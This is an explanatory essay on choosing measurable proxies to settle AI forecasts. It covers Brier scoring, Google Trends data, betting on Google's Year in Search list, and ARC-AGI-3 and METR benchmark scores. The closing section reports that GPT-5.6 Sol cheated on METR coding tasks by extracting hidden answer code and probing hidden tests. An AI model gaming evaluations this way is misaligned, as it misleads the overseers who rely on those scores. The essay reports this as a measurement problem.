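# Choosing measurable proxies to settle forecasts about AI progress

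## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a poor record of anyone's judgement unless somebody can later check whether it came true. Much of what people want to predict about AI is hard to check. No office publishes a figure for how much AI research machines now do, or for how far excitement about the technology has cooled. Forecasters therefore often predict a number that outsiders can look up, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue or how often people search for a word. That number is a proxy for the target, which is the event or state of the world the forecaster really cares about. A direct question asks about the target itself and leaves the answer to somebody's verdict, which avoids some of the problems with proxies but introduces others.

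### The parts of a question

The practice of writing such questions comes largely from forecasting tournaments and websites such as Metaculus, where users assign probabilities to possible future events. One fairly typical question is whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) will report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by 31 December. It comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of AI agents that writes questions and later looks up the answers.

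The target here is presumably how badly measles spread in the United States that year. The resolution criteria are the written rules for which facts settle the question and how. Here, they compare the number of cases in one country in one year with a threshold of 2,000. The resolution source is where someone looks up the deciding fact, here the CDC's published figure. After the deadline, someone checks the source and declares the answer, and this decision is the resolution. The one-line question leaves unclear whether a case counts if a child falls ill in late December but the CDC adds the case in January, so the full criteria have to specify this.

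Turning an idea into a question that can be scored takes most of the effort. Bosse and colleagues built a system that first produced 14,073 rough questions, which were clear in intent but too loosely worded to resolve, and then added resolution criteria to each. Just over a tenth of them, 1,499, passed the filters for quality, ambiguity, resolvability and duplication.

### The score

Once a question has an answer, the forecaster's probability can be scored, usually with the Brier score. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes this score as the average squared distance from the truth, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to any question scores 0.25.

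Some papers sum the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses that scale when it puts pure chance at 0.5. Bosse and colleagues use the smaller scale, on which their best forecasting model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.134 across the 1,499 questions. About 29% of those questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who knew only that rate could have answered 29% every time and scored about 0.21.

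The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

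Forecasters are tempted to report more confidence than they have. At a seminar that the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave about his forecasting tournaments, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 95% and turns out right has done fine, while one who says 100% and turns out right becomes the person everyone consults. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, replied that Brier scoring is meant to remove that reward. Brier scoring can remove it only for forecasters who care about their score.

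The rule rewards honesty about the question as written, which matters a great deal once a proxy has replaced the target. Tetlock's tournament once asked whether the French or Swiss medical teams investigating Yasser Arafat's death would find polonium in his remains. Some participants with strong views treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him and answered with a firm no. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have reached the body in several ways, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and gave higher probabilities. The teams did find evidence of polonium. Similarly, someone might be 80% sure that AI hype will fade but give only a 40% chance that Google searches for AI will fall. If asked about searches, she should answer 40%. Her 80% is never recorded, and a good score on the searches is no evidence that she was right about the hype unless the two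 are closely linked.

A single score is also very weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Each question yields one outcome, and Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-judged 70% from a poorly judged 60%.

### A prediction without criteria

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, publishes ten predictions about AI each year in his Forbes column. The fourth prediction in *10 AI Predictions For 2026* reads, "Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that level.

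The text beneath the headline adds detail, but none that would settle the forecast. Toews expects "noticeably less discourse about and interest in" the two concepts. He expects the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to talk less about superintelligent AI and more about businesses adopting AI. He also expects commentators, and people at cocktail parties, to turn to geopolitics and job losses. He says people won't reject the idea of AGI but will focus on it less, and that talk of it will become "far less common" without disappearing.

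This is clear as commentary, but it lacks nearly everything a forecasting question needs except a deadline. It combines several claims that might not all come true together, since executives might drop the subject while the public takes it up. It gives no threshold, and "noticeably" and "far less" suggest declines of different sizes. The baseline is also uncertain. Toews says that the talk was breathless at the start of 2025 and had already cooled during that year, so comparisons with January 2025 and December 2025 could give opposite answers. Finally, the prediction has no probability attached. Toews's firm counts five of his ten predictions for 2025 as having come true. If he had meant each of them as a certainty, his Brier score would be 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50% throughout. That is mostly a reason not to read the predictions in an annual column as certainties.

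Several measures could settle the 2026 prediction, each covering a different part of it. Google Trends publishes relative search interest in "AGI", which would reflect the curiosity of people who use Google. A count of news articles that mention the term would measure commentators' attention. It would include articles that attack the whole idea, which seems right because Toews predicts less attention, not more disagreement. A poll could ask people who work in AI whether they discuss AGI less than they did a year ago, which is about as close as anyone can get to measuring conversation at cocktail parties. Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, a page on a play-money prediction market, instead relies on Toews to say whether he was right.

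A complete version of the news forecast might ask, "Will the online archive of a named newspaper return at least 20% fewer articles containing 'artificial general intelligence' for 2026 than for 2025, as counted on 15 January 2027?" Anyone could forecast on that question and check the result. However, Toews didn't write it, and he might reasonably object to the choice of newspaper, the phrase or the 20% threshold.

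### What outsiders need in order to check

A question is third-party verifiable if someone other than the forecaster can check the answer without relying on the forecaster's word, and this requires more than a number on a web page.

The source has to be public in the practical sense that a stranger can get the fact from it. Bosse and colleagues generated a question about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or entities connected with Venezuela to its list. The list is open to all, but checking it means working through a database. The AI agents checking the answer searched the web instead, found no report of such additions and got the answer wrong. A lack of news reports is hardly evidence that a register has no new entries, though it is good evidence that a country was not attacked.

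Two people who read the source separately should also reach the same answer. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent resolve every question. Two of the copies had identical instructions, yet they disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions, all of which had already passed a strict filter for ambiguity. Some of the disagreement must come from careless reading rather than loose wording, but a question that is easy to misread is also flawed.

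A forecast must be scored independently of the forecaster. This rules out the simplest way to score Toews's prediction, which is to let him judge it himself, however fair-minded he is. It also casts some doubt on figures that a company publishes about itself when the forecaster works there or has invested in it.

The definition also has to mean the same thing at the deadline as it did at the start, which is hard to ensure with "AGI". American tax forms use the same three letters for adjusted gross income, so a careless count would include articles about tax. A more serious problem is that words go out of fashion. Toews has made a separate prediction for 2030, listed on Manifold as *"Agents" and "AGI" will be outdated terms*. If that comes true, a count of the word would fall even if people discussed the same idea just as much under another name, and a question about discourse would resolve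 "yes" because of a change in vocabulary.

Finally, the source has to exist and contain the required fact when the question is resolved. An expert forecaster who resolved a random 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues by hand had to annul three, which means closing them without an answer and leaving them out of the scoring. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection behind one of them. For the other two, the sources that the criteria allowed had never published the required figure. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate of annulment on Metaculus, where people write the questions, at about 8%. A source can also change. One question asked whether a US government page would list certain road-safety grants between two dates, but the page in January could not show what had been on it in November. One AI agent sometimes solved this by checking archived copies, while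 another accepted a "last updated" date inside the period as sufficient evidence. Criteria that name a fallback source and a date on which to read it avoid some of these problems.

### Rigor against relevance

Questions that meet more of these conditions tend to have narrower subjects. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question resolves within a set time and leaves no room for argument about who was right. It passes what he calls the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it meant. A relevant question bears on something people are arguing about. For example, policymakers care whether the eurozone will hold together. Forecasters in a tournament can be asked about the yield on Spanish government bonds instead, but a sceptic can fairly dismiss the answer as unimportant.

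Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) state the point more strongly in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*: "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions." Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) quote the line in *Future Indices* and treat it as one case of a wider problem, the gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure. "Precludes" is perhaps too strong for some cases, since whether a government will fall by a given date is a big question that resolves cleanly. The word fits much better when the target is a tendency or a mood, which is the sort of thing Toews predicted.

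The question set from Bosse and colleagues suggests that a strong demand for rigor favors topics where outcomes are easy to check. The largest group, with 337 questions, covered regulatory and policy actions, and others covered court cases, economic statistics and hurricanes. None of the twelve topic groups was AI. This is partly because the system started from news stories and company revenue forecasts, but institutions in the fields it covered also routinely publish dated, countable facts. Tetlock repeats a similar criticism of his own tournaments, that they resemble the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

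niplav (2024) observes in *Forecasters* that a question that is too broad drives people away, because they don't want to spend their time predicting the whims of whoever resolves it, while one that is too narrow misses what people cared about. Karger and colleagues conclude that no single question is enough, and recommend a portfolio in which some questions are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance, and others are hard to resolve but clearly relevant.

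Forecasts about AI progress are hard to score, partly because the field's central concepts are contested. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise. The field also changes so fast that a measure can become outdated before the forecast's deadline. Some of the most important outcomes are decades away, or would come too late for a score to help anyone.

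In practice, forecasters of AI can draw on five main families of proxy:

- Search interest, which shows how often people search for a term relative to its peak, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for AI models; Karger and colleagues use a score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030 as an early sign of much larger changes.
- Revenue and investment, which Page and colleagues used to stand for commercial spending on AI research.
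- Polls, whether of the public or of researchers in the field.
- Developers' own risk ratings, meaning the level of danger that a company assigns to its own model under its own safety rules.

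## Search-interest data as a resolution source

Google Trends is an obvious place to check whether people are losing interest in AI. It is free and open to anyone, and its charts go back to 2004. However, its numbers are not counts of searches, and the answer to a question written as if they were can change between December and January.

### How Google produces the number

On its help page, Google explains that it works from a sample, because it handles billions of searches a day and could not process them all quickly. For each day, week or month on a chart, it divides the sampled searches for a term by the sampled searches for anything at all in the same place and period. This gives the term's share. Google then rescales the shares so that the highest one on the chart reads 100. If s is the share in one week and m is the highest weekly share in the chosen window, that week reads

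100 × s / m,

which Google rounds to a whole number.

Every reading therefore depends on m, which depends on the window. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, a lesson for journalists, has readers chart interest in veganism for 2017 and then for the past five years. The peak is 100 on both charts but falls on different dates. Adding a second topic can also change the numbers, because both lines share one scale.

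Suppose a term makes up 0.10% of searches in one week and 0.20% in the next. A chart of those two weeks reads 50 and 100. In the third week the term is in the news and its share reaches 0.40%, so a chart of all three weeks reads 25, 50 and 100. A forecaster who predicted that the second week would read above 60 was right when that week ended but wrong seven days later, though the term's share of searches in the second week had not changed. The reverse can happen with a moving window such as "past 12 months", because the other weeks rise again once the peak drops out.

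*Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014) points out that a spike also makes the values around it coarser. If a term's ordinary weeks come to 2.4 on the new scale, they are rounded to 2. A 20% fall takes them to 1.92, which also rounds to 2, so the data don't show the fall.

The other problem is that Google Trends plots a term's share of all searches, so the line can fall even when searches for the term rise. If searches for a term grow by 10% in a year while all Google searches grow by 25%, the term's share becomes 1.10/1.25 = 0.88 of what it was, and the line falls by 12%. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* lesson on reading the data also warns that a falling line means a shrinking share and not necessarily fewer searches. The share may well be the better measure for a question about whether a subject is fading from public conversation, but it is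 the wrong one for a question about how many people are looking something up.

Google also removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time. It shows 0 for terms that very few people search for, so a 0 does not mean that nobody searched. It adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and warns that the chart for a rare term sometimes reflects this noise rather than real searches.

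Finally, a user has to choose between a search term and a topic. According to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, the term banana matches any search that contains the word, including "banana sandwich". Two words without quotation marks match searches that contain both in any order, while quotation marks restrict the match to the exact phrase. None of these catches misspellings, plurals or synonyms. A topic is a group of terms that Google judges to share one concept in any language, so the topic for London includes searches for "Londres". Google's lesson for journalists calls topics generally more reliable. Topics should also separate searches for artificial general intelligence from those for adjusted gross income, the tax term also shortened to "AGI". However, as *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* notes, Google doesn't disclose how it sorts searches into topics, so outsiders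 can't check what a topic contains.

### How much two downloads differ

Google keeps drawing new samples, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) reports that Google's servers store each result for up to 24 hours and draw a new sample after midnight UTC. Two people who check a chart on the same afternoon will see identical figures and may conclude that they are fixed.

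Sampling error is largest for rarely searched terms. If a week's sample contains about k searches for a term, the term's measured share of all searches has a typical sampling error of about 1/√k of its value. That is 1% when k is 10,000 and 10% when k is 100. Google doesn't disclose the size of its samples, so outsiders can't calculate the error for a real term. An error in the peak week matters most because Google scales every other reading to the peak. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) plots three downloads of searches for "GDP Growth" in Brazil, and one of them peaks on a different date from the other two.

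Several researchers have measured the differences by repeating requests. In *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, Cebrián and Domenech (2022) submitted the same four requests on six dates in February and March 2021. Each request covered travel-related searches for one Austrian city from June 2010 to February 2017, a period that had ended years earlier. The first download's correlation with the later ones still ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. When they fed each download into the same model of tourist arrivals, the one-month-ahead forecasts for Graz differed by up to 2,681 visitors, about 5% of the city's monthly average.

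*Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends* (Behnen, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) examines how this inconsistency varies with the search term and the time window. The German team repeated requests over several weeks for three German words: "sofa", "dachdecker" (roofer) and "kurzarbeit" (a scheme of reduced working hours that drew enormous interest when the pandemic began). The table shows how much readings for the same date typically varied across downloads, as a percentage of their average.

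| Search term | Daily readings | Weekly readings | Monthly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| dachdecker | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| kurzarbeit | 34.2% | 75.4% | 100.9% |

The very poor figures for "kurzarbeit" come largely from the years when hardly anyone searched for it. Readings near zero can double or drop to zero from one download to the next, even though the absolute change is tiny. Behnen and colleagues judged the data robust enough for practical use, with some care, for windows longer than about eight months, which Google reports by week or month. They were much more doubtful about shorter windows. Google told them the differences should be marginal and affect only terms with few searches, but search volume explained between a quarter and a half of the inconsistency. Changes in the index also showed no clear relation to changes in estimated search volume for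 two of the three words, which is a good reason not to read a Trends chart as a volume chart.

These differences can change a conclusion. *Reliability of Google Trends*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that the correlation between searches and infections in Italian regions changed substantially depending on the day the search data was downloaded.

The simplest remedy is to average several downloads. *Examining the Trends in Online Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, a study of searches about chronic lung disease in Singapore, repeated one request on seven consecutive days. It measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that none of the variation comes from differences between downloads. A single download scored 0.55 and the average of all seven scored 0.90. This is about what statistical theory predicts. If one download has reliability r, the average of n independent downloads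 has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is 0.895 for r = 0.55 and n = 7.

*The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) describes how to get several samples in one day by requesting slightly different windows that all include the date of interest. This needs care because a window that misses the peak will have a different scale.

Another remedy is to put a reference term on the same chart. Both terms' shares have the same denominator, the total number of searches, and Google divides both by the same m, so the total and m cancel out of the ratio of their readings. In the example where a term's searches grew by 10% but its share fell by 12%, comparison with a reference term whose searches stayed constant would have revealed the growth. Google suggests comparing a term with common searches such as foods, celebrities or the weather. It is hard to find a reference that stays level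 and is about the right size. Slate Star Codex's *Working With Google Trends* describes adding "suicide" to a chart of "psychiatry" and "psychiatrist". A spike in August 2016, apparently caused by the film *Suicide Squad*, made the original lines invisible.

In July 2025, Google announced a test version of a better solution, a service that lets programs request Trends data on a scale that stays the same from one request to the next (Google, 2025). It covers only the most recent 1,800 days. Only testers whose applications Google accepts can use it, so most people couldn't check the answer to a question that relied on it.

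None of these remedies helps if Google changes its method. *Infodemiologists Beware* reports that Google changed its sampling in a related data service for health researchers, affecting data from 1 January 2022 onward. Data downloaded before and after the change matched closely for 2019 to 2021 but much less closely for 2022. A forecaster comparing 2021 with 2022 could have mistaken the effect of the new sampling for a change in public interest.

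### Google Flu Trends

Averaging reduces sampling error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. A worse problem is that search data can drift away from what they are meant to measure. Google Flu Trends is the best-documented case. It estimated how much flu there was from the frequency of searches that had closely tracked the proportion of doctor visits by patients with flu-like symptoms.

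The pattern didn't last. *A Dynamic Linear Model to Forecast Hotel Registrations in Puerto Rico* (2015) summarizes a 2014 analysis by David Lazer and colleagues, which found that Google's estimate of flu was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. If the errors had been equally likely to go in either direction, about 54 of the estimates would have been too high. More downloads would not have helped, because the relation between searches and illness had changed.

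One likely reason is that Google kept changing how its search engine worked, which changed what people typed and clicked. Another is that people search for an illness when it is in the news as well as when they have it, so a frightening report about flu can prompt many healthy people to search.

Researchers could at least catch the error in this case, because doctors and health agencies were counting flu patients independently. Nobody keeps an independent count of AI hype, so if searches for "AGI" stopped reflecting how much people talk or think about it, the chart would not reveal it. A forecaster who uses such a chart needs some reason to expect searches to keep reflecting interest until the deadline, and a good fit in past years is only weak evidence that they will.

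### Attention and capability

Search data most directly measure the demand for information, according to IZA World of Labor. This makes them a reasonable proxy for public attention. Demand for information about AI was high in early 2026. *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* (Canback, 2026) compared American searches for the most popular AI terms with searches for sports, celebrities and other common subjects, and found that only YouTube and American football ranked above AI.

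Google warns that a spike in search interest shows only that many people searched for something for some reason, not that it is popular or "winning". Searches don't always reflect curiosity either, since someone who types "ChatGPT" into Google may just want to open the site.

Search interest is a very poor measure of what AI systems can do. A model could become much better at mathematics without most people hearing about it, and a lawsuit or a celebrity's remark could double searches for a model that hadn't changed at all. Searches might even fall as a technology improves and people get used to it, so a drop in searches is a poor way to settle a forecast that AI progress will stall.

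### Chatbots and the long series

Chatbots could weaken search data in a new way, since people can now put to ChatGPT the questions they used to put to Google. This would not matter if every subject lost searches at the same rate, because the share would stay the same. It matters if some subjects lose more than others. Let a be the proportion of a term's searches that move to chatbots, and b the proportion of all searches that do. The term's share is then multiplied by

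(1 − a) / (1 − b).

If 30% of searches about AGI move to AI tools but only 10% of searches overall do, the share falls to 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 of its former value. That would be enough to resolve a question about a 20% fall as "yes", even if interest in AGI hadn't declined. AI terms are probably among the most affected, because people who are interested in AI are more likely to use it. Canback, for example, reports spending two to three hours a day on ChatGPT.

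Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the search engine is changing, but it doesn't give values for a and b. In *Google's Last Last Year in Search*, Crotty noticed that Google's review of 2025 had replaced its "learn more" button with an invitation to catch up in AI Mode, a version of search that answers with generated text. According to Google's help page, Trends now leaves out internal searches by AI Mode and AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary results, which keeps machine-made searches from inflating the charts. It's unclear from the page whether a person's question to AI Mode counts as a search. Canback's comparison shows no sign that searches about AI had collapsed by March 2026, though it can't show how many there would have been without chatbots.

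On this evidence, chatbots have not made search data useless, but they are a good reason to distrust comparisons over long periods. The effect may be modest between 2025 and 2026. Comparing 2026 with 2019 would be less reliable, because people in 2019 had little choice but to use a search engine and many have since gained an alternative.

### Betting on Google's own list

Search interest has also decided large bets. Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, a set of lists of the year's notable searches. Users of the prediction market Polymarket could bet on who would rank first among people in the 2025 edition. Accrue's *#1 Searched Person on Google this year?*, a page that tracks the bet, lists 37 markets with a total trading volume of $57.1 million.

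Under the rule, the winner would be whoever ranked first in Google's official global list of trending people, and the rule gave the web page and menu path for finding it. If that person wasn't among the options, or if Google published no list by 31 March 2026, the answer would be "Other". The title was less precise than the rule because it asked about the most "searched" person, while the list ranked "trending" people, as Sherwood News' *Singer d4vd has been named top trending person on Google in 2025* reported. Google Trends elsewhere separates the searches with the highest volume from those with the largest increase, so a trader who read only the title could easily have bet on the person with the most searches instead of the top trending person.

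A more serious weakness was that Google compiles the list, so some people inside the company could see who was ahead before the result was public and anyone could check it. The singer d4vd came first when Google published the list on 4 December 2025. Squiffs reported in *Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner* that the market had given him a 0.2% chance on 29 November. One account had bet correctly on nearly every major candidate and made more than $1 million.

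In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer over these bets. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million using confidential company data and made about $1.2 million. *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, a summary of the complaints by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports the allegation that he first looked at the data around 15 October and began betting the next day. The complaints allege that on 27 November he looked again, learned that d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar, and bet on d4vd about three hours later. They also allege that he traded in at least 23 Year in Search contracts.

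These remain allegations. The engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in early September, according to a Wired report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed part of the story, saying that the employee had reached the material through a tool open to all employees and calling betting on it a serious breach of company policy. If the tool was open to all employees, a very large number of people could have known the answer early. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to state clearly that users may not trade where they might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome.

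An ordinary forecaster who copied the market's 0.2% on 29 November would have received a Brier score of 0.996, almost the worst possible. That score is a poor measure of her judgement of public attention, because Google already had the data that decided the question. A question about search interest is fairer when it depends on the public charts, which everyone sees at the same time.

People can also manipulate public charts by running extra searches. Google says it filters out most irregular activity but occasionally leaves some in so that the people responsible don't learn they were detected. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives 5 SEO Insights On Google Trends* recalls that some marketers made thousands of searches for obscure phrases to mislead competitors about what the public wanted. A single week's reading for a rare phrase is therefore a poor way to settle a forecast, while a year's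 average would take much more effort to move.

### A question about AGI

The prediction by Toews that talk of AGI will become less common in 2026 can now have a proper search-interest question. The first choice is what to count. The three letters would bring in American taxpayers, and the topic would leave the boundary to Google. The full phrase in quotation marks misses everyone who types only "AGI", but anyone can see what it includes, so the model question uses it:

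*Will average worldwide search interest in "artificial general intelligence" be at least 20% lower in 2026 than in 2025?*

1. On each day from 11 to 17 January 2027 (UTC), the resolver enters the phrase in Google Trends as a search term, in quotation marks and with no comparison term. The settings are worldwide, all categories, web search, and 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026.
2. The resolver downloads the weekly figures each day and publishes the file.
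3. For each file, the resolver averages the weeks that begin in 2025 and the weeks that begin in 2026, counting "<1" as 0.5, and divides the 2026 average by the 2025 average.
4. The question resolves "yes" if the mean of the seven ratios, before any rounding, is 0.80 or lower, and "no" otherwise.
5. If Google Trends fails to provide weekly figures on any of those days, the resolver uses the next available days up to 31 January. The resolver annuls the question if there are fewer than three files by then, or if more than ten weeks read 0 in any file.

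Both years come from the same chart, so a spike can't put them on different scales. Using seven downloads and averaging about 52 weeks in each year both reduce the sampling error. If weekly readings vary between downloads by 4.6%, as they did for "dachdecker" (German for roofer), and the errors are independent, the final ratio should have a typical error of about 0.3%. The phrase may be rarer than "dachdecker", which would make the error larger.

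Someone else who repeats the measurement in February might get 0.763 where the resolver got 0.760, but both would find that the 20% threshold was met and answer yes. They could reach different answers only if the result were very close to 0.80, in which case the resolution is based on the published January files.

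## Benchmark scores as a resolution source

Forecasts about what AI systems can do usually rely on benchmark scores instead of search interest. A benchmark tests the ability in question, and its score doesn't change with the day someone downloads it, as a Google Trends reading does. However, the score depends on how the tester ran the test as well as on the model, and a different testing method can change the score enough to reverse the answer to a forecasting question.

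### How a score comes about

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a good example because much about its testing is public. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and humans can solve all of them.

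ARC-AGI-3 has two main sets of games. Anyone can play the public games and study them while building an AI system. ARC Prize tests leading models on a "semi-private" set, which it sends only to providers that agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder. But OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them, compared with an official score of 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

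A model's name describes only part of what someone tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has several settings for how much it reasons before it acts, and its score varies with them. A tester also needs a harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. The harness determines how much the model remembers of earlier moves and whether it can run its own code or use other tools. More reasoning and longer games cost money, so the tester's budget can limit the score too.

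The scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, the median number among the people who completed that level. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 90% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If a model fails to finish the test, the remaining tasks count as incorrect, according to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

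Finally, somebody has to run the test and publish the result. If a model could score 95% but nobody tests it, a question about published scores resolves "no". ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and generally requires a commercial provider to earn more than $10 million a month. When Astra came out, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that its competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had no published score on ARC-AGI-3.

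### A 90% threshold on ARC-AGI-3

Someone who asked in March 2026, "Will any AI model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" would have had little reason to mention a harness, the software written around a model. The Decoder reported at the time that the official leaderboard gave every model the same prompt and allowed no custom harness, because ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who write the harness. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

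In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that testers should prefer these settings because they match how its models work in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

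ARC Prize used two harnesses to test Astra. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features, including the two OpenAI asked for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Astra's score on the Standard harness fell as low as 17.5% at other reasoning settings, but on the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

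The answer to the March question therefore depends on details that its author left out:

| What counts | Best score by 3 September 2026 | Above 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Any system on the public games, self-reported | 100% | Yes |
| ARC Prize's test of Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | Yes |
| ARC Prize's test of Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | Not yet |

On the loosest reading, the question resolved within three weeks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which mostly lists self-reported scores, has an entry of 95.3% from 14 April for a system described as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". ARC Prize submitted this entry itself, presumably to show how much of a score can come from the harness. Three systems by outside developers reached 99% or more in July. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with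 its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

The March question should probably resolve "yes", because ARC Prize ran the test itself on games that aren't public and the question's wording doesn't exclude the Provider Adapter. But a forecaster who gave 10% because she expected the original testing conditions to continue could fairly complain. Her Brier score is 0.81 if the Provider Adapter counts, but 0.01 if it doesn't and no model passes 90% on the Standard harness by the end of the year.

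Naming the official leaderboard in the question would have helped less than one might expect. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and a note on the leaderboard restricts entries to systems that cost less than that. All 12 Astra runs that ARC Prize reported cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. ARC Prize published them anyway and announced that the leaderboard would include results both above and below the limit from then on. A forecaster who had read the policy might have lowered her probability because of a limit that ARC Prize didn't enforce.

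The two harnesses also complicate questions about improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The gain of 54.9 percentage points is still very large, but a question with a threshold of 60 points would resolve yes under the first comparison and no under the second.

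Which harness a forecaster should use depends on what she wants to measure. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies on equal terms, and argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers can get from a product.

### Cheating and the time horizon

A score can also depend on somebody's judgement about what a model did during the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

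To estimate it, METR gives the model a large set of tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a human t hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. If k is 1, the model has a 20% chance on a task four times as long as its horizon.

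According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take humans between a few minutes and a day. If a model succeeds at most of them, few tasks are left to determine its curve, and a handful of results can change h substantially.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to expose the hidden tests.

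METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

A question about whether Sol's horizon was at least 24 hours would therefore resolve "no" under METR's usual rule and "yes" under both alternatives. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could make the horizon too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting them all as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

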